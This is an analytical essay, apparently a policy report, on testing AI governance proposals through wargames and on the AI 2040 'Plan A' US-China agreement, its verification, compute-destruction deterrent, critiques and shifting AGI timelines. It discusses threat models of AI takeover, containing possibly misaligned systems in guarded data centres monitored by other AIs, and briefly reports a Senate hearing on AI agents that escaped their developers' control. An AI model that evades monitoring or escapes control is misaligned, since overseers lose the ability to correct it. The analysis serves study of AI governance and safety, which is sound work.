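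Researchers could save time with what wargamers call a decision game, in which people read a description of a situation, say what they would do and explain why. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that these games take only an hour or two and lose little when played online. Researchers could give the company's report to one group of people playing the president and compare their decisions with those of a group that didn't get it. But with nobody playing the company, this test would miss loopholes such as the company avoiding reporting by claiming that its system can't quite take over the coding.

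Wargamers already have a category for such comparisons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a classification by the researcher Elizabeth Bartels that includes "alternative conditions" games, which vary the circumstances to see how decisions change. They don't report such a comparison for Intelligence Rising. The designers added governance policies to the game in 2023, but the paper excludes the games that used them. At RAND, Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between games to sharpen the discussion. They plan to judge which policies are best once they have enough runs of a single scenario.

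In one game of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and humans stayed in control. In another, China was the cautious and competent one, but it had less compute and influence to bargain with, and the AI systems won. The outcomes might differ because of which country led the effort, but with only one game of each kind, the players or the dice rolls could also explain the difference.

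Language models could make it much cheaper to run large numbers of games. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes an online version in which language models would play the other characters. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIA project in which people play war games alongside or against language models. In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, models from four AI companies each play their own developer. Such systems could help researchers find confusing rules before inviting human players. But running a thousand games with the same model is a bit like asking one person a thousand times, which partly brings back the problem of relying on a single author.

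### Who plays and who referees

People who choose to play AI war games are not typical of the people who would make the real decisions. All five conference games of Intelligence Rising were held at effective altruism community events, and many members of that community work on AI risk. In almost every game, at least one actor championed AI safety, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit may reflect the players' own views. RAND recruited officials from several agencies, but it did so partly by inviting people who had shown an interest in AI.

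Game designers reply that they need players who know the subject. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and the facilitators think this made the moves more realistic. RAND wanted players with varied experience so that they would notice different problems. This reply is a good one when the game is meant to find loopholes, since a loophole is real no matter who finds it, but it doesn't justify using the players' choices to predict how often a real president would order a stop.

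Players' national background also matters. The facilitators report that China usually behaves more rationally and predictably than America in their games. Of the 35 games that weren't fully remote, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China. The result may reflect how Western players imagine the Chinese government more than how it would behave. The facilitators also found that Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

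Facilitators can also push a game towards the outcome they expect. To limit this, wargamers sometimes have a separate group, known as a white cell, decide what the players' moves achieve. In matrix games, a structured comparison of each side's resources leaves less to the facilitator's discretion. These methods make rulings more consistent, but somebody still has to write the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop their own games and compare results. If a treaty collapses for the same reason in games with different rules and designers, the collapse is less likely to result from one team's assumptions.

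Even a perfectly neutral facilitator couldn't turn the results into real-world probabilities. If 3 out of 30 games end in a world war, that doesn't mean the real chance is 10 per cent. Players know that nobody will die, and they may prefer an exciting game to a cautious one. Smith and colleagues, citing the policy scholar Edward Parson, instead defend games as a way for researchers to explore how the parts of a problem fit together when nobody yet knows which factors are important.

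This kind of exploration needs fewer games than a comparison of policies. A treaty with a flaw that makes it collapse in 30 per cent of games has a 97 per cent chance of collapsing at least once in ten games. The designers can then look at what went wrong, change the treaty and play again. Ten games without a collapse would be much less conclusive, because a treaty that collapses in one game out of five still has an 11 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

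## A full worked test: the AI 2040 plan for a US–China agreement

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project published the scenario on 9 July 2026, with more than a dozen supplements on topics such as verification and economics. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) claims that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. He led the project, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also asks others to write competing scenarios.

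AI 2040 predicts only what would follow the deal. Someone can therefore accept its forecast while thinking that no American president would ever propose the deal, but not while thinking that the deal would collapse in 2033.

### From the chip count to superintelligence

The American president proposes the deal in 2029, after an election dominated by AI. The government has concluded that it can't slow American companies down on its own, because China would catch up. China's leaders accept partly because they share some American fears, such as job losses and AI that nobody can control. *Introducing Plan A* also points out that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

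Neither government trusts the other, so under the plan they start by finding out where the AI chips are. The steps appear in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide that a Japanese consultancy produced with the help of AI and updated in October 2026. First, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s' worth of computing power (the H100 is an Nvidia chip, used here as a unit) declare their purchases. Within a year, the governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s. The plan presents this as feasible because only a handful of factories make new AI chips and the biggest data centres are visible from space. During the search, companies stop all new training but keep running their existing models for customers.

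Alexander writes that the group expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and he refers readers to its supplement on covert projects for the method. In the main text, each government is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Both figures are estimates of how well a search would go.

Even a small share of hidden compute can be a lot of chips. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute, the total is equivalent to about 280 million H100s. Before the deal, the United States has about 80 per cent of it and China about 8 per cent, according to Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If each country hid 1.5 per cent of its own compute, China would secretly have the equivalent of about 340,000 H100s and the United States about 3.4 million. A search that misses the same share in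 each country therefore protects China much less than the United States.

The hidden chips matter less as legal compute grows. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, so even the secret American stock would be less than 0.01 per cent of the total. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden Chinese project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

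All the chips the governments find go to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Each country sends auditors to the other's sites, where monitoring equipment shows whether anyone is training a forbidden model. The crash programme for verification is meant to deliver this equipment in time. Other auditors work in the chip factories and make sure new chips go to licensed sites too.

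By the end of 2029, most other countries have joined the agreement, and the members form a body called the Consortium. Research starts again in 2030 under new rules. Companies must publish almost all their AI research, but customers' use of the models stays private. Outsiders can then see how each model was trained and raise the alarm if a company tries to give it a hidden loyalty. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and nobody gains much by racing to discover a secret algorithm.

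The United States and China also set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and raise it together. The Consortium prefers companies to improve their systems with more compute rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the ceiling stops rising. Billions of these systems then work on alignment. Because nobody is sure that the systems are themselves aligned, they stay inside guarded data centres while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. The data centres' external connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades.

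AI 2040 calls its last safeguard mutually assured compute destruction. America puts its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada, within reach of American forces. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either government catches the other cheating, it can stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

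This resembles the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction of Hendrycks and colleagues, except that in *AI 2040* both countries agree to make the sabotage easy.

By 2040, researchers have learned to build AI that they can trust, and regulators let companies move towards superintelligence. Governments also give aligned AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to run day-to-day policy. Alexander says superintelligence follows so soon after this handover only for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time.

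AI 2040 doesn't recommend waiting that long before the handover, because agreements tend to break down. The American–Russian nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on the hardware a university might own, and inspectors couldn't find all of it.

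### Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* also contains shorter stories about other plans America might follow, with labels close to those Marsh used in December 2025. Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, and Hamamoto's guide reproduces his estimates. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
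|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Lets companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
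| S | Agrees with China to halt frontier development for years | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

These figures were current on 4 October 2026, when Hamamoto checked them. The AI Futures Project keeps revising the scenario and its supplements, so older articles may give different odds. People also confuse the columns. Hamamoto's first version reported 42 per cent as the plan's chance of success, but that figure is the chance of a great future if America attempts the plan.

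All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in early 2031, about a year after an automated coder and slightly later than the 2030 date in the group's announcement. Under Plan A, it takes about six years to get from an automated coder to AI that could take over.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors agree more about Plan A than about the race. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70 to 81 per cent under Plan A, and from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Plan A therefore improves the odds by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Because Greenblatt expects a smaller gain, he should be much more worried about anything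 the plan might make worse.

### The dry tinder objection

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study the fire. The agreement stops companies from improving their algorithms quickly but lets them build far more data centres. If the agreement collapses, they can use the extra compute for an intelligence explosion.

His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own numbers. World compute grows fivefold a year from 2030, which makes it about 100 times larger by the start of 2033. It then grows more slowly and is about 10,000 times larger by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The 100-fold increase therefore makes it about 25 times faster (5²), and the 10,000-fold increase about 625 times faster (5⁴). In general, multiplying compute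 by *C* multiplies the speed by roughly *C*^0.7.

The table shows what would happen to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The rows for 2031 and 2032 apply the same growth rate to an earlier collapse.

| Agreement collapses at the start of | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 times | 3 times | 4 months |
| 2032 | 25 times | 10 times | 5 weeks |
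| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

The factor of five is uncertain, but the objection doesn't depend much on it. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, a collapse in 2040 would still lead to an explosion that took about three weeks.

Published research adds to the problem. Companies can study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the Consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that leaves the agreement could immediately start using all the banned ones. Because the plan helps companies and countries catch up, more of them could also start an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might do so first.

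How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would be without the plan. A pessimist might give humanity a 25 per cent chance of surviving a race without the plan, 90 per cent if the agreement lasts until 2040, and 10 per cent if it collapses. He should support the agreement if it has at least a 19 per cent chance of lasting. An optimist who puts the same three chances at 90, 98 and 60 per cent should support it only if it has at least a 79 per cent chance of lasting.

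An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 57 per cent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. That is easily enough for the pessimist but not for the optimist, who would need an annual risk of about 2 per cent. Davidson makes the same point with more extreme cases. If extinction is already 99 per cent likely, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the plan might cause the disaster it was meant to avert.

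### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, and Davidson had raised it when he commented on a draft. Its answer is mutually assured compute destruction. If both countries are sure to lose their data centres if either cheats, neither should cheat. Davidson doubts that the countries would follow through.

If America starts a secret intelligence explosion in 2033, China has two weeks to notice it, make sure it isn't a false alarm, decide what to do and destroy the sites. By 2040, that falls to 14 hours. In that time, the American government could copy the new model's weights to a safe place, disable the shutdown mechanism in the chips and send troops to protect the data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country from having any military presence near its own sites.

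Even with enough time, China might prefer not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects retaliation. In *AI 2040*, the same fear would discourage China from punishing American cheating, because China would expect America to destroy the Chinese data centres in return.

Acting would also leave China further behind. In 2040, America has 35 per cent of compute, China has 20 per cent and everyone else has 45 per cent, so China has more than half as much as America. But each country also keeps some old chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If only those survived, China would have a tenth as much compute as America. China's leaders would have to fear misaligned AI enough to accept this, and stay that afraid for more than a decade.

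Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because the cheating country could use its chip factories and robots to replace them. The plan therefore puts the factories and robots in special economic zones that the other country can also destroy. By 2035, AI and robots do about 85 per cent of all work in the scenario, measured by economic value, so carrying out the threat would wreck most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects companies to resist this arrangement much harder.

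He suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a fault in the monitoring equipment could then destroy the economy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, worries about false alarms even when people make the decision. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, whereas these data centres are meant to be easy to destroy. In a crisis, each government might strike early for fear of losing its chance.

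The arrangement also gets harder as more countries catch up. If Europe's data centres were split between places that America could reach and places that China could reach, America would have to rely on China to destroy some of them, so China and Europe could cheat together.

### Scaling software first

Davidson instead proposes banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, the race would start with much less compute.

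The AI Futures Project has a good reason for preferring compute. With enough of it, companies can build more capable systems that still write out their reasoning in words people can read. Better algorithms may lead to systems that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, which would make misaligned goals harder to detect. Davidson accepts this but thinks somebody will have to learn to align such systems eventually.

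Software also leaks more easily, which helps hidden projects. Under Plan A, new data centres make the hidden chips a shrinking share of the world's compute. If governments banned new data centres, a hidden share of 1.5 per cent would stay about the same, and its owners could run any algorithm they stole. Davidson thinks companies could reduce this problem with better security and with algorithms that work well only at very large scale or on particular chips.

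He isn't sure which approach is safer, and believes the AI Futures Project isn't either. His main argument for starting with software is that it is easier to reverse. If researchers find that they can't align systems that reason in neuralese, governments can allow more data centres. If governments started with data centres and then found that nobody could verify the agreement quickly enough, they would have to destroy very expensive factories and data centres.

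This is a strong argument about the order of steps, though it assumes governments could keep dangerous algorithms from spreading in the meantime. A leaked algorithm is as hard to undo as a finished data centre, and that difficulty is why AI 2040 chose compute.

### Help to China and political will

Davidson's other big worry is that the plan helps China. It raises China's share of compute from 8 to 20 per cent and gives Chinese companies all the published American algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race. He thinks this could lead to a single global dictator. But he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of a dictatorship, and he remains sympathetic to it overall.

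This would be hard to fix without giving China less reason to sign. An agreement that kept China's share at 8 per cent would protect America's lead but make permanent the weakness China hoped to escape.

Other critics object to the politics. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, a columnist compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the group had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn it into something more compelling. His reply answers a complaint about the plan's presentation better than a complaint about how it expects leaders to behave. The group defends having America make good choices in the scenario by arguing that a recommendation has to describe somebody following it.

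This defence covers the decision to sign in 2029 but is weaker for the years that follow, which the authors present as a prediction. America holds presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and a new president could decide that the danger was exaggerated. Friedman also objects that the authors treat Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. Canada would host Chinese data centres that its closest ally had promised to attack in a crisis.

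The economic forecasts also drew criticism. In the scenario, real GDP grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. The American government uses fees on compute and robots to pay every adult $45,000 that year and about $1 million in 2035. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario could include such growth, since even 50 per cent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The authors say they are uncertain about the numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy. Slower growth would leave less money to win over people who had lost their jobs, though it wouldn't make the chips harder to count.

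The missing decision procedure is a bigger problem for the capability ceiling than for most other parts of the plan. If both governments have to agree before the ceiling rises, the more cautious one can block any increase indefinitely, and the other will be more and more tempted to leave. If either can raise it alone, it doesn't constrain either of them. The authors reply that even a loose arrangement would improve on the status quo, which is reasonable for the first year or two. But by 2035 the two governments would be deciding whether billions of expert-level AI systems were safe, with weeks or less to react if the agreement collapsed.

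### A longer halt

Some people who take the danger as seriously as the authors do would rather stop AI development, which is the aim of Plan S and of MIRI's draft agreement. In the Plan S story, the two countries ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, while existing models keep running. By the end of 2030, the ban covers 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. AI research becomes taboo, much as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

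AI 2040 is "sympathetic to Plan S" and says it might be better than Plan A. It also acknowledges that Plan S is simpler and therefore harder for regulators with little expertise to get wrong. AI 2040 prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade. Researchers would have had only weak AI systems to study in that time, so the race would restart with alignment less advanced than under Plan A.

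The dry tinder objection weakens this argument. Plan A could also collapse, which would leave the world with far more compute. Researchers would have made more progress on alignment but might have only two weeks to use it. Which plan is better therefore depends on how much alignment research the extra AI systems can do before a collapse, which nobody can estimate well.

### What the detail revealed

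Davidson could not have made his calculation if the AI Futures Project had only called for America and China to slow down together. He needed to know how fast compute would grow, how much that would speed up an intelligence explosion and what share each country would have. Friedman could discuss the problems of hosting data centres in Canada and Mongolia because the plan named those countries. These details gave both critics something specific to attack, and their criticism led to a better understanding of what the agreement would require.

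A reader of a one-sentence proposal could also have complained that world leaders won't cooperate, and the 90 pages did little to answer that complaint.

The authors tested some of the plan's assumptions more than others. Alexander says they spent a lot of time on why China would accept the deal and how each side could catch the other cheating. But they took America's willingness to make the deal as a premise. In the main story the agreement lasts until 2040, so neither government has to decide whether to destroy the other's data centres, though a supplement covers how the deal might decline. Davidson found the biggest weakness by asking what would happen if a government faced that decision. A tabletop exercise could start at that point, with one group of players representing a Chinese government that has just discovered an American violation and has two weeks to respond.

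### Starting at home

The authors soon changed their minds about what should come first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, says it may be better to regulate American companies first and then seek an international agreement. Regulating American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American algorithms. The week before the paper was published, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

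The post contains four tentative proposals:

- The government could temporarily ban companies from improving their most capable models, including internal ones.
- It could require them to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish.
- It could let them use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
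- It could set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors check that each company stays below it.

The authors would start with the simplest measure and move towards the risk limit, adopting only one of the two measures in between. Publishing the safety research is meant to save auditors from deciding what counts as safety, because a company that secretly used the 25 per cent to make its models more capable would have to share the results with its competitors.

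AI 2040 illustrates the risk limit with hypothetical assessors who estimate a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies race at full speed, and around 40 per cent if the limit is in place and America stays ahead of China. For three companies, the 40 per cent translates into a limit of roughly 1 per cent per company per month, which gives them a combined chance of about 42 per cent of causing a takeover within 18 months. The authors are highly uncertain about the real numbers and offer these only as an example. They call such a limit enormously high and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They also admit that a hostile government could abuse the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that a fixed share of compute would be harder to abuse in this way.

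These proposals partly make up for the missing decision procedure, since they give regulators something to measure. They are much less detailed than *AI 2040*, and the group spent less than a week on them.

On 9 September the group added a one-page summary for policymakers to the *AI 2040* website. According to Hamamoto, the summary reduces the plan to finding the world's AI compute, pausing training while verification improves, then restarting research under public scrutiny. It calls for "self-destruct switches" on data centres. Its immediate requests include chip tracking and enforcement of existing export controls.

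Kokotajlo also discussed domestic limits in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the interview, give the example of letting companies use 20 per cent of their compute for research and development.

On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) asked for much more transparency and for companies to move compute away from automating AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their compute on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10 per cent. The August proposal would have left 5 per cent for this work, so these numbers are best read as illustrations. His five-minute statement did not mention Plan A or China.

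Senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, and several senators supported more public reporting of incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

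## Testing proposals against different arrival dates

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, and the equipment for verifying it has to be ready by then. If AI systems take over programming at the leading companies in 2027 instead, the same plan starts too late, even if the rest of it is sound. Any proposal that needs preparation can fail this way. Analysts can check for this by subtracting the preparation time from the assumed arrival date to find the latest date work can begin.

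A measure's margin is the date of the AI milestone it has to precede minus the date the measure starts to work. If the milestone arrives in June 2029 and the measure starts to work in January 2029, the margin is five months. A negative margin means the measure starts to work after the milestone arrives.

Lead time is the period between the decision to act and the measure's first effect. It includes the time to pass a law, build equipment, and hire and train staff. Suppose Congress takes a year to fund inspection equipment, engineers then take two years to build it, and an agency takes nine months to hire and train inspectors. Done one after another, these steps take three years and nine months. If the agency hires and trains the inspectors while the engineers build the equipment, the lead time is three years. If the agency also finds money in an existing budget, the engineers can start while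 Congress debates, and the lead time falls to two years.

### One programme and three dates

Suppose the American government starts a verification programme in January 2027 and wants the equipment ready before any company has an automated coder. If the programme takes two years, the upper end of the range in *Introducing Plan A*, the equipment will be ready in January 2029. In April 2026, the median forecast for an automated coder from Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, was mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The median from his colleague Lifland was mid-2030 (AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, 2026). In an August update, the AI Futures Project calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept progressing at 75 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

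| Automated coder arrives | Whose date | Equipment ready in January 2029 is |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | AI Futures Project, August 2026, at 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace | 18 months late |
| Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's median, April 2026 | 6 months late |
| Mid-2030 | Lifland's median, April 2026 | 18 months early |

All three dates come from one small organisation whose members share most of their evidence, yet the programme looks hopeless under one date and comfortably achievable under another.

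A margin calculated from a median also does not show how likely the measure is to be late. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. By his estimates, a three-year programme that started in January 2027 would have a 40 per cent chance of finishing before an automated coder arrived.

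Delay matters more for some measures than others. If the verification equipment is six months late, governments have to either pause without it or let companies continue past the point when the pause should have started. Marsh's proposed congressional committee would also take two years, but it could subpoena company leaders in its first few months. A whistleblower law that passes late still protects everyone who speaks up afterwards.

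If a policy would be ready too late, a government can finish it sooner or postpone the AI milestone. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. (The group admits that it hadn't made this clear before.) A policy that slows companies down would therefore move the forecast date later.

Suppose an automated coder would arrive at the end of 2027 if progress continued at full speed. A rule that halved the pace of progress from January 2027 would stretch the remaining 12 months to 24, so the coder would arrive at the end of 2028, almost exactly when the equipment was ready. If the rule took effect in July 2027, it would stretch only the last six months, and the equipment would still be ready six months after the coder arrived.

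### How AI 2027 has held up

Forecasters can also use a dated scenario to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. They compare the scenario with what has happened so far, then adjust its remaining dates to the pace they observe. An event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 32 months at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and 40 months at 60 per cent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July they added a note that newer data suggested closer to 75 per cent. In August the project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

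The results behind these averages were very uneven. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, the team had predicted a top score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best system scored 74.5. The length of coding task that AI systems could handle grew at 66 per cent of the pace in the mistaken graph that accompanied the story, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the actual model. The grade therefore depends on which of the two is treated as the prediction.

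The graders also had to choose how to combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and the graders reasonably didn't want compute to make up almost half the grade, so they averaged within each category before averaging across categories. This gave 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, a difference of 10 to 20 points.

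One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software, where progress was only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. When the blog Second Thoughts cited this number, one of the graders replied that it was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The score is therefore weak evidence of how fast progress has been since then.

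The political and strategic predictions are harder to quantify. In the story, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this by August. It thought the story was roughly right to put China about six months behind. It also thought OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker security than OpenBrain has at that stage, because they couldn't yet protect themselves against AI agents. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another at the end of 2025, while the story gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months.

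Marsh's Plan C relies on the leading company to use some of its lead for safety work. Whatever the arrival date, a plan like this leaves little time for that work if the lead is two months or less.

### The November revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when *AI 2027* came out and 2035 by November 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, his median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, while Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

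In August the group compared three ways of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive, based on METR's time horizons, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the third method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their normal speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

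The weak point is the starting value for how much AI speeds up people's work. A METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. With everything else unchanged, a starting value of 1.04 gives an arrival date of spring 2030, while a value of 4 gives autumn 2027.

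Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The group admits its forecasters may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed what they already thought.

METR reported new evidence in November, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

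Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was now progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of AI reaching that speed by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

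A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. If it arrives by the end of 2027, the verification equipment in the example will be at least a year late. Lifland and colleagues now want the whole industry to pause and governments to negotiate an international agreement afterwards.

They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement in a straight line gave a date before the end of 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their August model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the overall conclusion.

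Much of this evidence comes from one company, and outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers.

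Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is compatible with the 70 to 90 per cent grade from August, which also covers measures such as revenue and benchmark scores. But the speed-up was one of the worst-graded predictions in February, and nine months later it was ahead of schedule. Because that change reflects both real progress and differences in how people measured the speed-up, this number alone is a poor basis for setting a policy's start date.

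### People who expect later dates

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent. He thinks the forecasters moved their estimates in the right direction but should have done so months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect extreme risks to be a few years away, and that many of their premises remain hotly contested.

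Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He looks instead at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend projected. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released anything as detailed.

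He and METR are therefore mostly describing different companies and measuring different things. Anthropic could be moving faster than its rivals, or its benchmark scores could be growing faster than its systems' usefulness. Readers could better judge which explanation is right if Anthropic published the same kind of data as OpenAI.

Much later dates usually refer to a different milestone. Sarma and colleagues mention that in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away.

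| Milestone | Forecaster | How the median moved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 to mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Automated coder | Lifland | Early 2032 to mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 to 2027 (November 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | About 2030 to 2027 (November 2026) |
| Machines outperform humans at every task | Surveyed AI researchers | 2060 to 2047 (between the 2022 and 2023 surveys) |

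The verification equipment, due in January 2029, could arrive too late even if the surveyed researchers' estimate of 2047 is right. That estimate is for AI that can do everything better than people, and AI could take over programming long before then. The programme may therefore have much less than 18 years to spare.

### What to do when the date moves

Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They mean that the general shift towards nearer dates should matter more to governments than any one forecaster's revision. That is reasonable advice for an agency deciding whether to hire AI experts, but bad advice for anyone running a two-year programme. If the automated coder arrives in mid-2030 instead of mid-2027, the programme finishes 18 months before it rather than 18 months after.

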